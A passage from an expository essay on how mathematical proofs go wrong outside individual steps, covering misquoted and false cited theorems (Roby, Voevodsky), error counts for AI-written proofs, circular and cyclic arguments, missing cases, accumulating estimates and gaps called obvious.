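In fact, every one of these integrals is n · (1/n) = 1. Step 1 is right, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 2 omits a hypothesis of the theorem it cites. The usual version, the dominated convergence theorem, requires a single function g with a finite integral such that |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for every n and every x. No such g exists here. It would have to be at least n between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n, so the area under it there would be at least n · (1/n − 1/(n + 1)) = 1/(n + 1). Adding these areas for all n gives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit.

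Condition 3 fails again, and this time a checker can find the fault by looking up the theorem and checking each hypothesis. This is easier for a theorem in every analysis textbook than for one that appears in a single specialised paper.

#### A misquoted theorem about divided powers

*Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) explains that Norbert Roby made an error of this kind in a 1965 paper on divided powers. In ordinary arithmetic, the expression xⁿ/n! makes sense because we can divide by n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). In other number systems, such division may be impossible. Divided powers are functions that still make sense in these systems and obey the same algebraic rules as the expressions xⁿ/n!. One of these rules is that xᵐ/m! times xⁿ/n! equals a certain whole number times xᵐ⁺ⁿ/(m + n)!.

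Roby wanted to show that a certain algebra has divided powers. He built this algebra from a module M, a collection of objects that can be added together and multiplied by the numbers of some system R. Its symbol is Γ_R(M). For his proof, he needed to know what happens when the number system R is enlarged to a system S. The module then has to be enlarged too, to allow multiples by the new numbers, and the enlarged module is written S ⊗_R M. Roby had already proved the correct rule in an earlier paper:

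S ⊗_R Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗_R M)

The symbol ≅ means that the two sides have the same structure. In the proof of Lemma 8 of the 1965 paper, he quoted the rule as:

S ⊗_R Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M)

He had enlarged the module on one side only. A simple case shows that the difference matters. Let R be the real numbers, S the complex numbers, and M the complex plane. We can divide by n! in both R and S, so each algebra consists of ordinary polynomials, with one variable for each dimension of the module. M has two dimensions over the real numbers, so the left side consists of polynomials in two variables with complex coefficients. M has only one dimension over the complex numbers, so the right side of the misquoted rule consists of polynomials in one variable. The right side of the correct rule has two variables, which matches the left.

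Roby then used the misquoted rule to transfer divided powers from Γ_R(M) to Γ_S(M). This step is valid if the rule is true, so a checker who accepted the citation would have had no reason to object to it. The mistake was easy to miss because Roby was quoting his own theorem and the two versions differ by only a few symbols.

A good deal of later mathematics also depended on it. Divided powers are a basic tool of crystalline cohomology, a theory that Andrew Wiles and his collaborators used in proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández write that most specialists treat the divided power constructions as black boxes, using the stated properties without going back to the proofs. The full details take more than 100 pages. The error was found when Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London and his colleagues began to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem and had to translate such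 older results into Lean. The discovery was accidental, according to a summary of a New Scientist report quoted by Wheeler (2024) in "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof".

Roby's theorem is true nonetheless. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a proof that avoids the bad step, and Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández have written an argument based on the same idea in Lean. Their version still takes one proposition about simpler modules as an axiom, but they name it, so readers know what remains to be proved. Fermat's Last Theorem now also has a complete Lean proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude produced it in 11 days, and Buzzard says that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

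#### A false lemma, quoted correctly

An author can quote a result exactly and still be wrong because the result is false. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, describes how this happened with one of his own lemmas. He worked on motivic cohomology, which studies shapes defined by polynomial equations. In 1992 and 1993 he wrote a paper called "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", and several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999 or 2000 he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He found a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006.

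This story supports both sides. In Voevodsky's own paper, the error lay in the proof of a lemma, and somebody found it by checking every step. In later work that relied on the paper, the error lay in a premise, so a reader could have checked every inference there without finding it. Careful step checking therefore works, but only if someone applies it to the text that contains the faulty inference. Voevodsky thought that people seldom check a technical argument this way when it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

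Spencer Bloch published an influential paper on the subject in 1986. Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its Lemma 1.1, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. A new proof, in which 30 pages replaced a single paragraph of the original, became public only in 1993, and mathematicians took years to accept it. Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander had relied on Voevodsky's paper partly to avoid using Bloch's lemma, and did not know that Voevodsky's paper also contained an error.

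Another case from the same talk shows that an error can be hard to locate even when there is strong evidence that it exists. In 1989 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about higher-dimensional structures called ∞-groupoids. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued, using a counterexample, that their main result could not be true. If the counterexample was correct, their proof had to break at least one of the five conditions, but Simpson could not show which one or where. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky remained sure that they were right until 2013. Other researchers stopped using the result, but none of them pressed the two to settle the matter.

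Voevodsky told these stories to explain why he had turned to computer proof assistants, so he had a reason to choose striking ones. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be* counts two errors in about 60 of his papers. The figure covers only known errors by one unusually prominent author, so we cannot infer from it how common false lemmas are. But the stories show that a false lemma can survive for years in a paper that specialists read closely.

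### How often AI proofs fail in these places

The stories about Roby and Voevodsky cannot show what share of errors lies in definitions, side conditions and citations, but Kong and colleagues offer some counts for AI-written proofs. They gave AI models 245 problems from university examinations, textbooks and a student contest, then sorted the failed proofs of two models by type of error. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the best prover in their test, and the other was Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model. They also had both models check the 888 expert-annotated proofs and sorted the errors each one missed.

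| Type of error | GPT-5.5: failed proofs | Intern-S2: failed proofs | GPT-5.5: missed as checker | Intern-S2: missed as checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to prove the wrong thing, such as the opposite of a true claim | 27 | 36 | 0 | 1 |
| Misreads the problem | 14 | 12 | 11 | 33 |
| Adds an unjustified assumption | 10 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Misapplies a theorem | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes an unjustified logical leap | 13 | 41 | 51 | 100 |
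| Reasons in a circle | 4 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Asserts something false | 8 | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| Miscalculates | 1 | 11 | 15 | 32 |
| Leaves the argument incomplete | 1 | 10 | 14 | 45 |
| Cites the wrong step of its own proof | 1 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Other | 13 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 94 | 177 | 112 | 251 |

Wrong definitions have no row of their own. The closest row is misreading the problem, which includes mistaking what a mathematical object is or where a condition applies. Misreadings, unjustified assumptions and misapplied theorems are all errors in what a proof takes as given, and together they account for 26 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures (28 per cent) and 29 of Intern-S2's 177 (16 per cent). Logical leaps, false assertions and miscalculations, which a check of a single step is designed to catch, account for 22 of GPT-5.5's failures (23 per cent) and 70 of Intern-S2's (40 per cent).

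These figures fit the idea that as a prover gets better at individual inferences, a larger share of its errors lies in its premises. But they come from only two models, and the comparison depends on how we group the rows. Some of the false assertions may be misremembered facts, which would count as bad premises. If all of them were, GPT-5.5 would have 34 failures from premises and 14 from inferences, and Intern-S2 would have 47 and 52.

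Misapplied theorems are rare, with two cases for one model and one for the other. But the categories overlap, so some errors involving side conditions may be counted in other rows. For example, Kong and colleagues illustrate an incomplete argument with a proof that takes limits at two points without ensuring that a function is continuous there, which is a missing side condition.

The benchmark also provides almost no evidence about errors in citing other papers. Its instructions allowed the models to use only well-known theorems, with a score of zero for using any result not taught in school or basic university courses. A model that followed them could not misquote an obscure lemma as Roby did. In the table, a citation error means that a proof uses a correct statement but refers to the wrong one of its own steps. Research papers routinely rely on specialised results, so misquotation could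 be much more common there.

An automatic checker classified each proof as valid or invalid. When Kong and colleagues tested it on 94 proofs outside its training data, it accepted about 79 per cent of the valid ones and rejected 85 per cent of the invalid ones. Some proofs counted as failures in the table may therefore be valid, and the checker has probably accepted some invalid ones.

The right-hand columns count against a strong version of the claim that errors lie outside the steps. When the two models acted as checkers, they most often missed unjustified logical leaps, which made up 51 of GPT-5.5's 112 misses and 100 of Intern-S2's 251. Kong and colleagues suggest that checkers struggle to examine an argument as a whole. That explains some of the missed errors, such as incomplete arguments, but a logical leap usually lies within a single step. The paper does not report how many errors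 of each type the 888 proofs contain, so we can't calculate how often the models detected each type. Both models were given entire proofs, so the test does not show what they would have missed if given one step at a time.

### Writing every premise into the step

Defenders of step checking can reply that most of these errors survive only because the writer left something out. Their remedy is to make every step carry its definitions, the hypotheses of any rule it uses, and the exact wording of any result it cites. The writer must then show that each hypothesis holds, and the checker must look for that too. The faulty step about exchanging a limit and an integral would become:

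- Cited theorem: if fₙ(x) tends to f(x) for every x, and if some g with a finite integral satisfies |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for all n and x, then the integral of fₙ tends to the integral of f.
- First hypothesis: holds with f = 0, by step 1.
- Second hypothesis: holds with g = …

The writer cannot fill in the last line, and a checker who sees only this one step will notice.

The same discipline exposes most of the other false proofs. The two steps about divisors would contain different definitions of "prime", and comparing them takes no mathematical skill. The proof about horses would need a line stating that some horse belongs to both groups. The obvious candidate is horse 2, but when there are only two horses, horse 2 is not in the first group. The AI proof about curves would have to list "a shortest curve exists" among its premises, with no earlier step to support it. Roby would have had to copy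 out his own theorem, and could then have compared the right-hand sides and noticed the missing S ⊗_R.

Barkallah and colleagues build part of this into their automatic checker. When one module of a proof uses the conclusion of another, the checker must confirm that the first module has proved the other's premises. They demonstrate this on a proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier lemma established that a certain set of numbers could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the earlier statement but not the later one. The checker was given the exact wording of the earlier lemma and rejected the later one. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, but the error is much like Roby's. In both cases, the author proved one statement and then used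 a stronger one.

Explicit premises can also keep correct proofs from being rejected. In the benchmark by Kong and colleagues, Intern-S2 rejected 17 valid proofs, five of them because it interpreted an object or convention differently from the proof's author. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about routine steps that mathematicians usually omit. Stating definitions would prevent many of the misinterpretations. Writing out the routine steps should make a strict checker accept valid proofs more often, but the longer proofs would give it more lines on which to make a mistake.

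In the method of Barkallah and colleagues, a language model adds this detail when it rewrites an ordinary proof as modules. They acknowledge that the result may not be faithful to the original. If the model adds a hypothesis that the author forgot, the checker may approve a proof that the author did not write. They therefore include an optional stage in which a model compares the two versions and corrects any differences. Checking the modules one at a time cannot replace this stage, because it requires judging whether the two texts mean the same thing.

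A proof can state every definition explicitly and still use one that the problem did not intend. Kong and colleagues describe an AI proof in which the model replaced the problem's condition |x| > M, which covers large positive and large negative values of x, with x > M, and so ignored the negative values. A writer could make this mistake and still write "for all x > M" in every step, with consistent definitions and correct inferences. Only someone who compared the last line with the original problem, and understood both, would see that the proof covers half of what it should. Condition 5 requires this comparison. It is easy when the proof and the problem use the same words in the same sense, but it takes judgement once the writer has rephrased the problem.

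Definitions that no object satisfies raise a similar difficulty. The proof that every final number equals 1 is already explicit and correct. Requiring an example of every object that a proof defines would be too strict, because mathematicians often define an object in a proof by contradiction to show that it cannot exist. Euclid's geometry and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem both contain many such arguments. The checker therefore needs to know what a definition is for to decide whether the lack of an example is an error.

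Even a theorem quoted word for word can be false outside its original context. Suppose a textbook announces at the start of a chapter that all groups in it are commutative (ab = ba), and thirty pages later states the theorem "for all a and b in a group, (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ". An author who copies only that sentence has copied a false statement, because it omits the assumption of commutativity. A step checker who sees only the quotation and the step that uses it will find that they match. To find the error, someone must open the book and look for the assumptions that apply to the theorem.

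A cited result can be false even when it is quoted with every hypothesis. Quoting Voevodsky's lemma more carefully would not have revealed its error. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all of them. Some of the stated theorems had counterexamples. Another mistake was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, where he and his co-author had described certain mathematical objects incorrectly, though the theorem still seems to hold. The results give no error rate for the literature, because the sample is small, he chose the papers himself, and he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed.

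His experience does suggest that trying to refute cited results is a practical way to test them. When an AI system claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in a few minutes, whereas verifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Attempting a refutation is therefore much less work than checking a proof, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the lemma is true.

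Castillo-Ramirez adds that journals rarely publish corrections and that specialists know of many mistakes that nobody has written down. He would like each paper to have a public record of reported errors, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Without one, a checker can confirm that a proof quotes a published theorem accurately and still not know that specialists stopped trusting the theorem years ago.

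## Circular arguments, missing cases and estimates that do not combine

An author can define every term consistently, check every side condition and quote every theorem correctly, and still write a proof whose steps do not fit together. Two lemmas may depend on each other, a case may be missing, or many small errors may add up to a large one.

### Lemmas that depend on each other

Here are two lemmas about prime numbers.

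- Lemma A: There is a largest prime. Reason: by Lemma B there are only finitely many primes, and any finite, non-empty collection of numbers has a largest member.
- Lemma B: There are only finitely many primes. Reason: by Lemma A there is a largest prime p, so every prime is one of the numbers from 2 to p.

Each lemma follows from the other, so a checker who takes premises as given will pass both, even though Euclid showed that both are false. The argument that explicit, checked steps are enough relied on finding the first step with a false conclusion, because all of that step's premises would be true. There is no such first step here, because each false lemma rests on the other.

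This loop is easy to notice on a single page, but harder to see when part of it lies in a cited work or when the same claim appears in different words. Euclid's parallel postulate amounts to the claim that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point off the line. Mathematicians tried for centuries to derive it from his other axioms. In 1663 John Wallis correctly derived it by adding the assumption that every triangle has similar triangles (with the same angles) of every size. If a student justified that assumption by citing Euclid's theorems on similar triangles, the argument would be circular, because Euclid's proofs of those theorems use the parallel postulate.

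Given Euclid's other axioms, Wallis's assumption is equivalent to the parallel postulate, so the student has assumed the conclusion, and a better citation would not help. In hyperbolic geometry, those other axioms hold but the parallel postulate is false. Wallis's assumption is false there too, because two triangles with the same angles always have the same size.

### Numbering the lemmas

An author can prevent loops by numbering the lemmas and letting each proof cite only lower-numbered lemmas. The numbers then fall with every citation, so a chain of citations can never return to the lemma where it started. Someone checking the proof of Lemma 7 only has to confirm that the lemmas it cites are among Lemmas 1 to 6. Lamport's step numbers work this way, and the same rule would enforce the ban on loops in the dependency graphs of Barkallah and colleagues.

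Any finite set of lemmas without a loop can be numbered so that each lemma cites only lower-numbered ones. At least one lemma must cite none of the others. Otherwise a reader could keep following citations backwards and, with only finitely many lemmas, would eventually return to one already visited, which would be a loop. The author numbers that first lemma 1, sets it aside, and repeats the process with the rest, using the next number each time.

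The rule covers only citations that have numbers. In the L'Hôpital example, every step cited lower-numbered steps, but the loop ran through a textbook proof of the derivative of sine. Two preprints could form a similar loop if the first takes a lemma from the second and the second proves that lemma with a theorem from the first. Publication dates would act as numbers for the whole literature if authors cited only finished, older papers, but they also cite forthcoming work and revise preprints that others have already cited.

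Numbering also misses a claim that returns in different words:

- Lemma 1: Some whole number is at least as large as every prime. Reason: well known.
- Lemma 2: There is a largest prime. Reason: Lemma 1.
- Lemma 3: There are only finitely many primes. Reason: Lemma 2.

The lemma numbers are in order, but Lemma 1 is Lemma 3 reworded. A checker can catch this by asking for a proof of Lemma 1. If the author supplies a reference instead, the checker has to read it to find out what it relies on.

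### When logicians allow loops

Some loops are harmless. Logicians study cyclic proof systems, in which a proof may refer back to a statement that it has not finished proving. Berardi and de' Liguoro (2026), in *Global Trace Condition for Injective Transition Graphs*, give an example with three definitions. A number is natural if it is 0 or comes directly after a natural number. It is even if it is 0 or comes directly after an odd number, and odd if it comes directly after an even number. The proof has two parts:

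- Every even number is natural. Reason: an even number is either 0, which is natural, or n + 1 for some odd n. By the claim about odd numbers n is natural, so n + 1 is too.
- Every odd number is natural. Reason: an odd number is n + 1 for some even n. By the claim about even numbers n is natural, so n + 1 is too.

The two claims cite each other, as Lemmas A and B do, but each cites the other for a number smaller by one. The claim for 5 relies on the claim for 4, which relies on the claim for 3, and so on down to 0, which is natural by definition. Nothing gets smaller when "there is a largest prime" and "there are finitely many primes" are each derived from the other. The same distinction applies to programs in which two functions call each other. Such a program is sure to stop if the input shrinks with every call. Berardi and de' Liguoro treat the soundness of cyclic proofs as a special case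 of a test for whether programs stop.

A cyclic proof can use only correct rules and still be unsound. Brotherston and Simpson (2010), in *Sequent calculi for induction and infinite descent*, call a derivation a "pre-proof" if it applies a correct rule at every point but may go on forever, as a loop does when unrolled. They give a pre-proof of the false claim that any two statements A and B contradict each other. It endlessly repeats the rule that someone who assumes "A and B" may assume A and B separately, and it never reaches a contradiction.

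To exclude such cases, they add a requirement called the global trace condition. It applies to every infinite path that starts at the conclusion and moves repeatedly from a statement to one of its premises. From some point on, each such path must have a quantity that can be followed along it, never grows, and shrinks infinitely often. In the example about even and odd numbers, this quantity is the number itself.

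To prove soundness, suppose the conclusion is false. Since every rule is correct, a false statement must have a false premise, which has a false premise in turn, and so on. This path can't end, because it could end only at an axiom, and axioms are true. By the global trace condition, some quantity on the path shrinks infinitely often and never grows. That is impossible for a whole number, and for the more general quantities that Brotherston and Simpson use. The argument relies on both the correctness of each rule and the global trace condition, which is a property of the whole proof.

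In *Circular Induction*, a report written in 2010, Lucanu, Roşu and colleagues (2026) describe another way to make loops safe, which is to restrict how a proof may use the claim it is still proving. They warn that without this restriction one could prove that the infinite lists 0, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … are equal. Two lists are equal if their first entries match and the rest of one equals the rest of the other. Both of these lists start with 0. If the proof could assume that the lists are equal and then delete the first entry from each, it would follow that the rest are equal too, which would complete the proof. The restriction forbids using the claim this way because doing so takes the lists apart.

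The global trace condition can be hard to check because it concerns every endless path. Leigh and Wehr (2023), in *From GTC to Reset*, note that the problem is PSPACE-complete in general, so no known method is fast for all large proofs. They annotate each statement with a record of the progress made so far. A checker then only has to inspect each simple loop, one that visits no statement twice, which takes polynomial time. Like the numbers on lemmas, the annotations are extra information that the author writes down so that smaller checks can establish a property of the whole proof.

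Ordinary induction avoids the problem. *CycleQ* (2021) points out that the validity of a proof by structural induction is in effect a question of its form. The author of an informal proof can therefore replace a sound loop with an induction. For the even and odd numbers, let P(n) be the statement that both claims hold for n. The author proves P(0), then derives P(n + 1) from P(n), and no claim depends on itself.

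### Missing cases and leaked assumptions

Proofs by cases can fail even when there is no loop. Here is a proof that x² ≥ x for every real number x.

1. If x ≥ 1, then x² ≥ x. Reason: multiply both sides of x ≥ 1 by x.
2. If x ≤ 0, then x² ≥ x. Reason: x² is never negative, and here x is not positive.
3. Therefore x² ≥ x for every x. Reason: steps 1 and 2.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct, but the theorem is false for x = 1/2, whose square is 1/4. The author forgot the numbers between 0 and 1. Step 3 relies on the unstated premise that every real number is either at least 1 or at most 0, which a checker would reject at once if the author wrote it down. In a proof with forty cases, the last line may be only "this completes the proof". To judge it, the checker has to collect the cases from many pages and compare them with everything the theorem covers.

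An author can also cover every case and still use an assumption outside its scope. Here is a proof that if ab = ac, then b = c.

1. Suppose a is not 0. Then b = c. Reason: divide ab = ac by a.
2. Suppose a is 0. Then b = c. Reason: step 1.
3. Therefore b = c. Reason: a is either 0 or not 0.

The theorem is false, since 0 · 1 = 0 · 2. Step 1 is correct under its assumption that a is not 0, but step 2 uses the result after that assumption has ended. Step 2 looks trivially right to a checker who sees only the premise "b = c", but a checker who sees "if a is not 0, then b = c" will see that the premise does not apply. Lamport's rules about which steps may cite which would also forbid the citation.

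A less obvious mistake of this kind, in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem, went unnoticed until Percy Heawood reported it in 1890. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In one case, Kempe had coloured every country but one, and its five neighbours used all four colours. He freed a colour with two exchanges, each of which swapped two colours throughout a connected part of the map. Either exchange works on the original colouring, but Kempe assumed that the second would still work after the first had changed that colouring. The first can recolour countries that the second depends on, so carrying out both may not free a colour. The theorem is true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help of a computer in 1976.

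### Small errors that add up

Estimates can fail to combine even when each is correct. Suppose an author approximates a quantity in n stages and makes an error of exactly 1/n at each stage.

1. The error at each stage tends to 0 as n grows. Reason: 1/n tends to 0.
2. The total error tends to 0. Reason: a sum of quantities that tend to 0 also tends to 0.

In fact the total error is n · (1/n) = 1 for every n. The rule cited in step 2 is correct for a fixed number of terms, but here the number of terms grows with n.

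The same mistake gives the wrong length for the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. Suppose the diagonal is approximated by a staircase of n equal stairs. Each stair has length 2/n, and the piece of diagonal beside it has length √2/n, so the error per stair is (2 − √2)/n, which tends to 0. An author who overlooks the growing number of stairs will conclude that the length of the staircase tends to that of the diagonal. But the staircase always has length 2 and the diagonal has length √2, so the total error is 2 − √2, about 0.59, however small the stairs are.

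The proof lacks a uniform bound that is small enough for the number of terms, that is, a number bₙ such that each of the n errors is at most bₙ and n · bₙ tends to 0. For example, if every error is at most 1/n², the total is at most 1/n. A uniform bound that tends to 0 is not enough by itself, because in the first example 1/n bounds every error and n times that bound is 1.

The notation o(1), which stands for any quantity that tends to 0, makes it easy to miss that estimates do not combine. A lemma might state that one replacement causes an error of o(1), and thirty pages later the author might make n replacements and still call the total error o(1). The lemma is true, and the mistake is in the line that combines the errors. A careful checker should reject that line if it reads "n errors of o(1) add up to o(1)", but may well pass it if it reads "combining these estimates". If the lemma states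 that each error is at most 5/n², anyone can check the combined bound of 5/n by multiplying by n.

Defenders of step checking recommend writing out every premise, which would turn each of these mistakes into a line that fails a step check. But such a line depends on many parts of the proof, so whoever checks it needs the exact statement of every part. Someone also has to notice when such a line is missing.

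### Reviewing the assembled proof

Another response is to check the parts first and then have someone read the whole proof. This second reading can also miss errors. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, AI systems that read entire proofs still accepted many invalid ones.

*STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that uses both kinds of check. Many runs of a language model propose proof strategies and look for flaws in one another's proposals. Once a strategy is definite enough, the system divides the proof into numbered sections and lists the earlier sections that each one may use. This is the numbering rule for lemmas, so the planned sections cannot depend on one another in a circle. A local reviewer compares each finished section with its assigned task and with the sections it depends on. If the reviewer finds a defect, the system rewrites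 only that section.

When all the sections are in place, a global verifier reads the original problem and the complete proof. It looks for definitions that change between sections, results used under the wrong assumptions, omitted cases, and a conclusion that differs from the theorem. It also receives the local reviews, so it can check whether a later section relies on a claim that a local reviewer accepted only conditionally. Its instructions include the warning that "a ready local verdict is not itself a proof". Several verifiers work independently, and the system rejects the proof if any of them finds a concrete fatal defect. If an error involves two sections, the report identifies the one that supplies the result and the one that misuses it. The system then revises the proof or looks for a new strategy.

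One problem that Lin and colleagues gave the system shows why someone has to check the whole proof. Donald Knuth asked whether the arrows of a certain network with m³ points can be divided into three cycles, each of which visits every point exactly once. A proposed solution consists of rules that assign the arrows leaving each point to the three cycles. Checking each point can confirm that every proposed cycle enters and leaves it once, but the arrows assigned to a cycle might still form several separate loops. Six points with one arrow in and one arrow out each, for example, could form one ring or two triangles. The system produced proof drafts of 46 and 75 pages for two constructions that cover even values of m.

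Lin and colleagues also tested the system on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from recent papers at three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. An automatic grader with access to a reference proof scored the answers.

| Method | Proofs accepted by the grader |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 30.3% |
| Stellar Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% |
| Stellar Colosseum with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.0% |
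| GPT-5.6 Pro alone | 68.0% |
| Choosing between the two Stellar Colosseum proofs | 71.0% |

The best result, 71.0 per cent, thus comes from two runs of the system and a further selection step. For each problem, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of the proof from the Gemini 3.1 Pro run. If it judged the proof correct in at least five, that proof became the final answer. Otherwise, the final answer was the proof from the other run. The published percentages imply that exactly one of the two proofs was acceptable for 137 problems. This step selected the acceptable proof for 118 of these (86 per cent). Using only the internal verifier from the Gemini 3.1 Pro run would have done so for 99 (72 per cent), and a coin toss for about half.

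These figures suggest that AI reviewers can often tell a good complete proof from a bad one, at least as the grader judges them. Small differences in the table mean little, because the grader's reported accuracy was a little over 90 per cent on the expert-labelled proofs used to tune it. The results also do not show how much the global verifier contributes. The rise from 30.3 to 54.0 per cent also reflects the search for strategies, the many competing drafts, the division into sections and the local reviews, and Lin and colleagues report no run with only the global verifier switched off. They also do not report how many proofs failed the global check after all their sections had passed the local one, which would be more direct evidence of how often correct sections combine into an unsound proof.

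## Hard gaps inside steps labelled obvious

The parts of a proof can connect soundly even if one unproved line contains nearly all of the difficulty. Here is a proof that the cube root of 2 is irrational, meaning no fraction of whole numbers equals it.

1. Suppose that the cube root of 2 is a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Reason: assumption, for contradiction.
2. Then 2 = a³/b³. Reason: cube both sides.
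3. So 2b³ = a³. Reason: multiply both sides by b³.
4. So b³ + b³ = a³. Reason: 2b³ is b³ + b³.
5. No positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes. Reason: obvious.
6. So no such a and b exist. Reason: step 5 contradicts step 4.

Every line except step 5 is school algebra or simple logic. Step 5 is Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. Leonhard Euler published a proof of it in 1770, more than a century after Fermat stated it, and later mathematicians found a gap in Euler's argument. If the author split steps 2 to 4 into twenty smaller steps, a checker could approve more than 90 per cent of the steps without learning anything about whether step 5 is true.

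This theorem does not need the whole of step 5. The number of factors of 2 in 2b³ is one more than a multiple of 3, while the number in a³ is a multiple of 3, so 2b³ cannot equal a³. A checker who thinks of this argument may approve the proof even though the author did not supply the argument.

### Routine, hard and false

An author might call any of these three claims obvious:

- n² + n is even for every whole number n.
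- No positive cube is the sum of two positive cubes.
- n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards.

The claim about n² + n is routine, because n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of two consecutive numbers is even. The claim about cubes is true but hard. The claim about primes is false, since n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41², but a reader who tests only n from 0 to 39 will get a prime each time.

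A reader can fill a routine gap in a moment, and the proof remains sound. If the missing reasoning is hard, the author has shown only that the theorem follows from another claim, which somebody still has to prove. If that claim is false, the argument fails, although the theorem may still be true.

Hard gaps also expose a weakness in the five conditions for a sound proof. Condition 2 requires each conclusion to follow from its premises. If "follow" means only that the conclusion cannot be false when the premises are true, then a one-line proof of any established theorem, with "obvious" as its only reason, meets all five conditions. Like the circular proof about sin(x)/x, such a proof gives a doubter no reason to believe its conclusion. For a step to pass, the checker must therefore be able to see why its conclusion follows, using only the step and what the proof's intended readers know.

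### What "obvious" can mean

The logician Martin Davis proposed a formal definition of an obvious inference in *Obvious Logical Inferences* (1981). An inference is obvious under this definition if it can be proved using at most one instance of each premise, so that a general rule is applied to only one choice of objects. For example, we can infer that ABCD is a rectangle from "every square is a rectangle" and "ABCD is a square" by applying the general premise once, to ABCD.

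The conclusion a < d follows from the premises a < b, b < c and c < d by the rule that x < y and y < z together give x < z. It is not obvious in Davis's sense, because we have to use the rule twice, first to get a < c and then to get a < d. Most people would call it obvious, but a limit of this kind is useful to designers of proof-checking programs because it sets a point at which the program stops searching for a missing reason. In 1987 Piotr Rudnicki, who worked on the proof-checking system Mizar, defined another class of obvious inferences, intended for checkers used in teaching. His definition directly gives an algorithm for deciding whether an inference belongs to the class.

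Some inferences leave out no premise and are still far from obvious. Suppose travellers can get from any town in a country to any other, either entirely by plane or entirely by road. They can combine flights, so if they can fly from x to y and from y to z, they can fly from x to z. They can combine roads in the same way, and every road runs in both directions. It follows that either they can fly from every town to every other, or they can drive from every town to every other.

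If travellers can get from any town to any other by plane or by road, changing at other towns if necessary, and all roads run both ways, then they can either fly from every town to every other or drive between every two towns. Few people see this at once, though the proof is short. If travellers cannot fly from town a to town b, they can drive between them. For any other town c, they cannot fly both from a to c and from c to b, since that would get them from a to b by plane. So they can drive between c and either a or b, and because a road route joins a and b, they can drive between c and a. Every town is therefore connected by road to a, and through a to every other town. Logicians credit the puzzle to Jerzy Łoś. The inference is not obvious under Davis's definition, because using each rule once is not enough to prove it.

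His definition accepts some inferences that take people an hour to work out. Suppose someone writes out the rules and clues of a difficult Sudoku cell by cell, in sentences such as "if the top-left cell is 5, the cell beside it is not 5". None of these sentences is a general rule, so each has only one instance. "The bottom-right cell is 7" then counts as an obvious consequence if it follows at all. The definition limits only how often a proof may use each premise, so a proof can meet it and still take a person a long time to find.

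It also applies only when all the premises are stated. In ordinary mathematical writing, "obvious" often stands in for unstated premises as well as missing inferences. Step 5 of the proof about the cube root of 2 has no stated premises, so nobody can count how often it uses them.

In *Intentional Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis distinguishes three kinds of gap by looking at what the author had in mind. A gap is enthymematic when the author has a sequence of statements in mind but does not write all of it down. It is untraversed when the author has not tried to check directly that each statement in the sequence follows from earlier ones. It is inferential when the sequence the author has in mind is not a proof. Fallis argues that mathematicians sometimes knowingly accept proofs with untraversed gaps, including some that nobody in the field has filled in.

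All three gaps can look the same to a checker, who sees the word "obvious" in each case. An author who writes step 5 might know a complete proof for cubes, remember only that the claim is true, or have a wrong proof in mind. To find out which, the checker has to ask the author for the reasoning or work it out independently.

For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020), the philosopher Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee, and found that refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps in published proofs. It does not and should not remove them all, because a gap can be acceptable for one reader and not for another. A specialist can use the fact that a differentiable function is continuous without comment, while a first-year student may be expected to prove it. Calling a step "obvious" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom. A checker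 could define "obvious" to mean "a reader with this training can write down the missing reasoning without a new idea", and test this by asking such a reader to do it.

### First Proof's second batch

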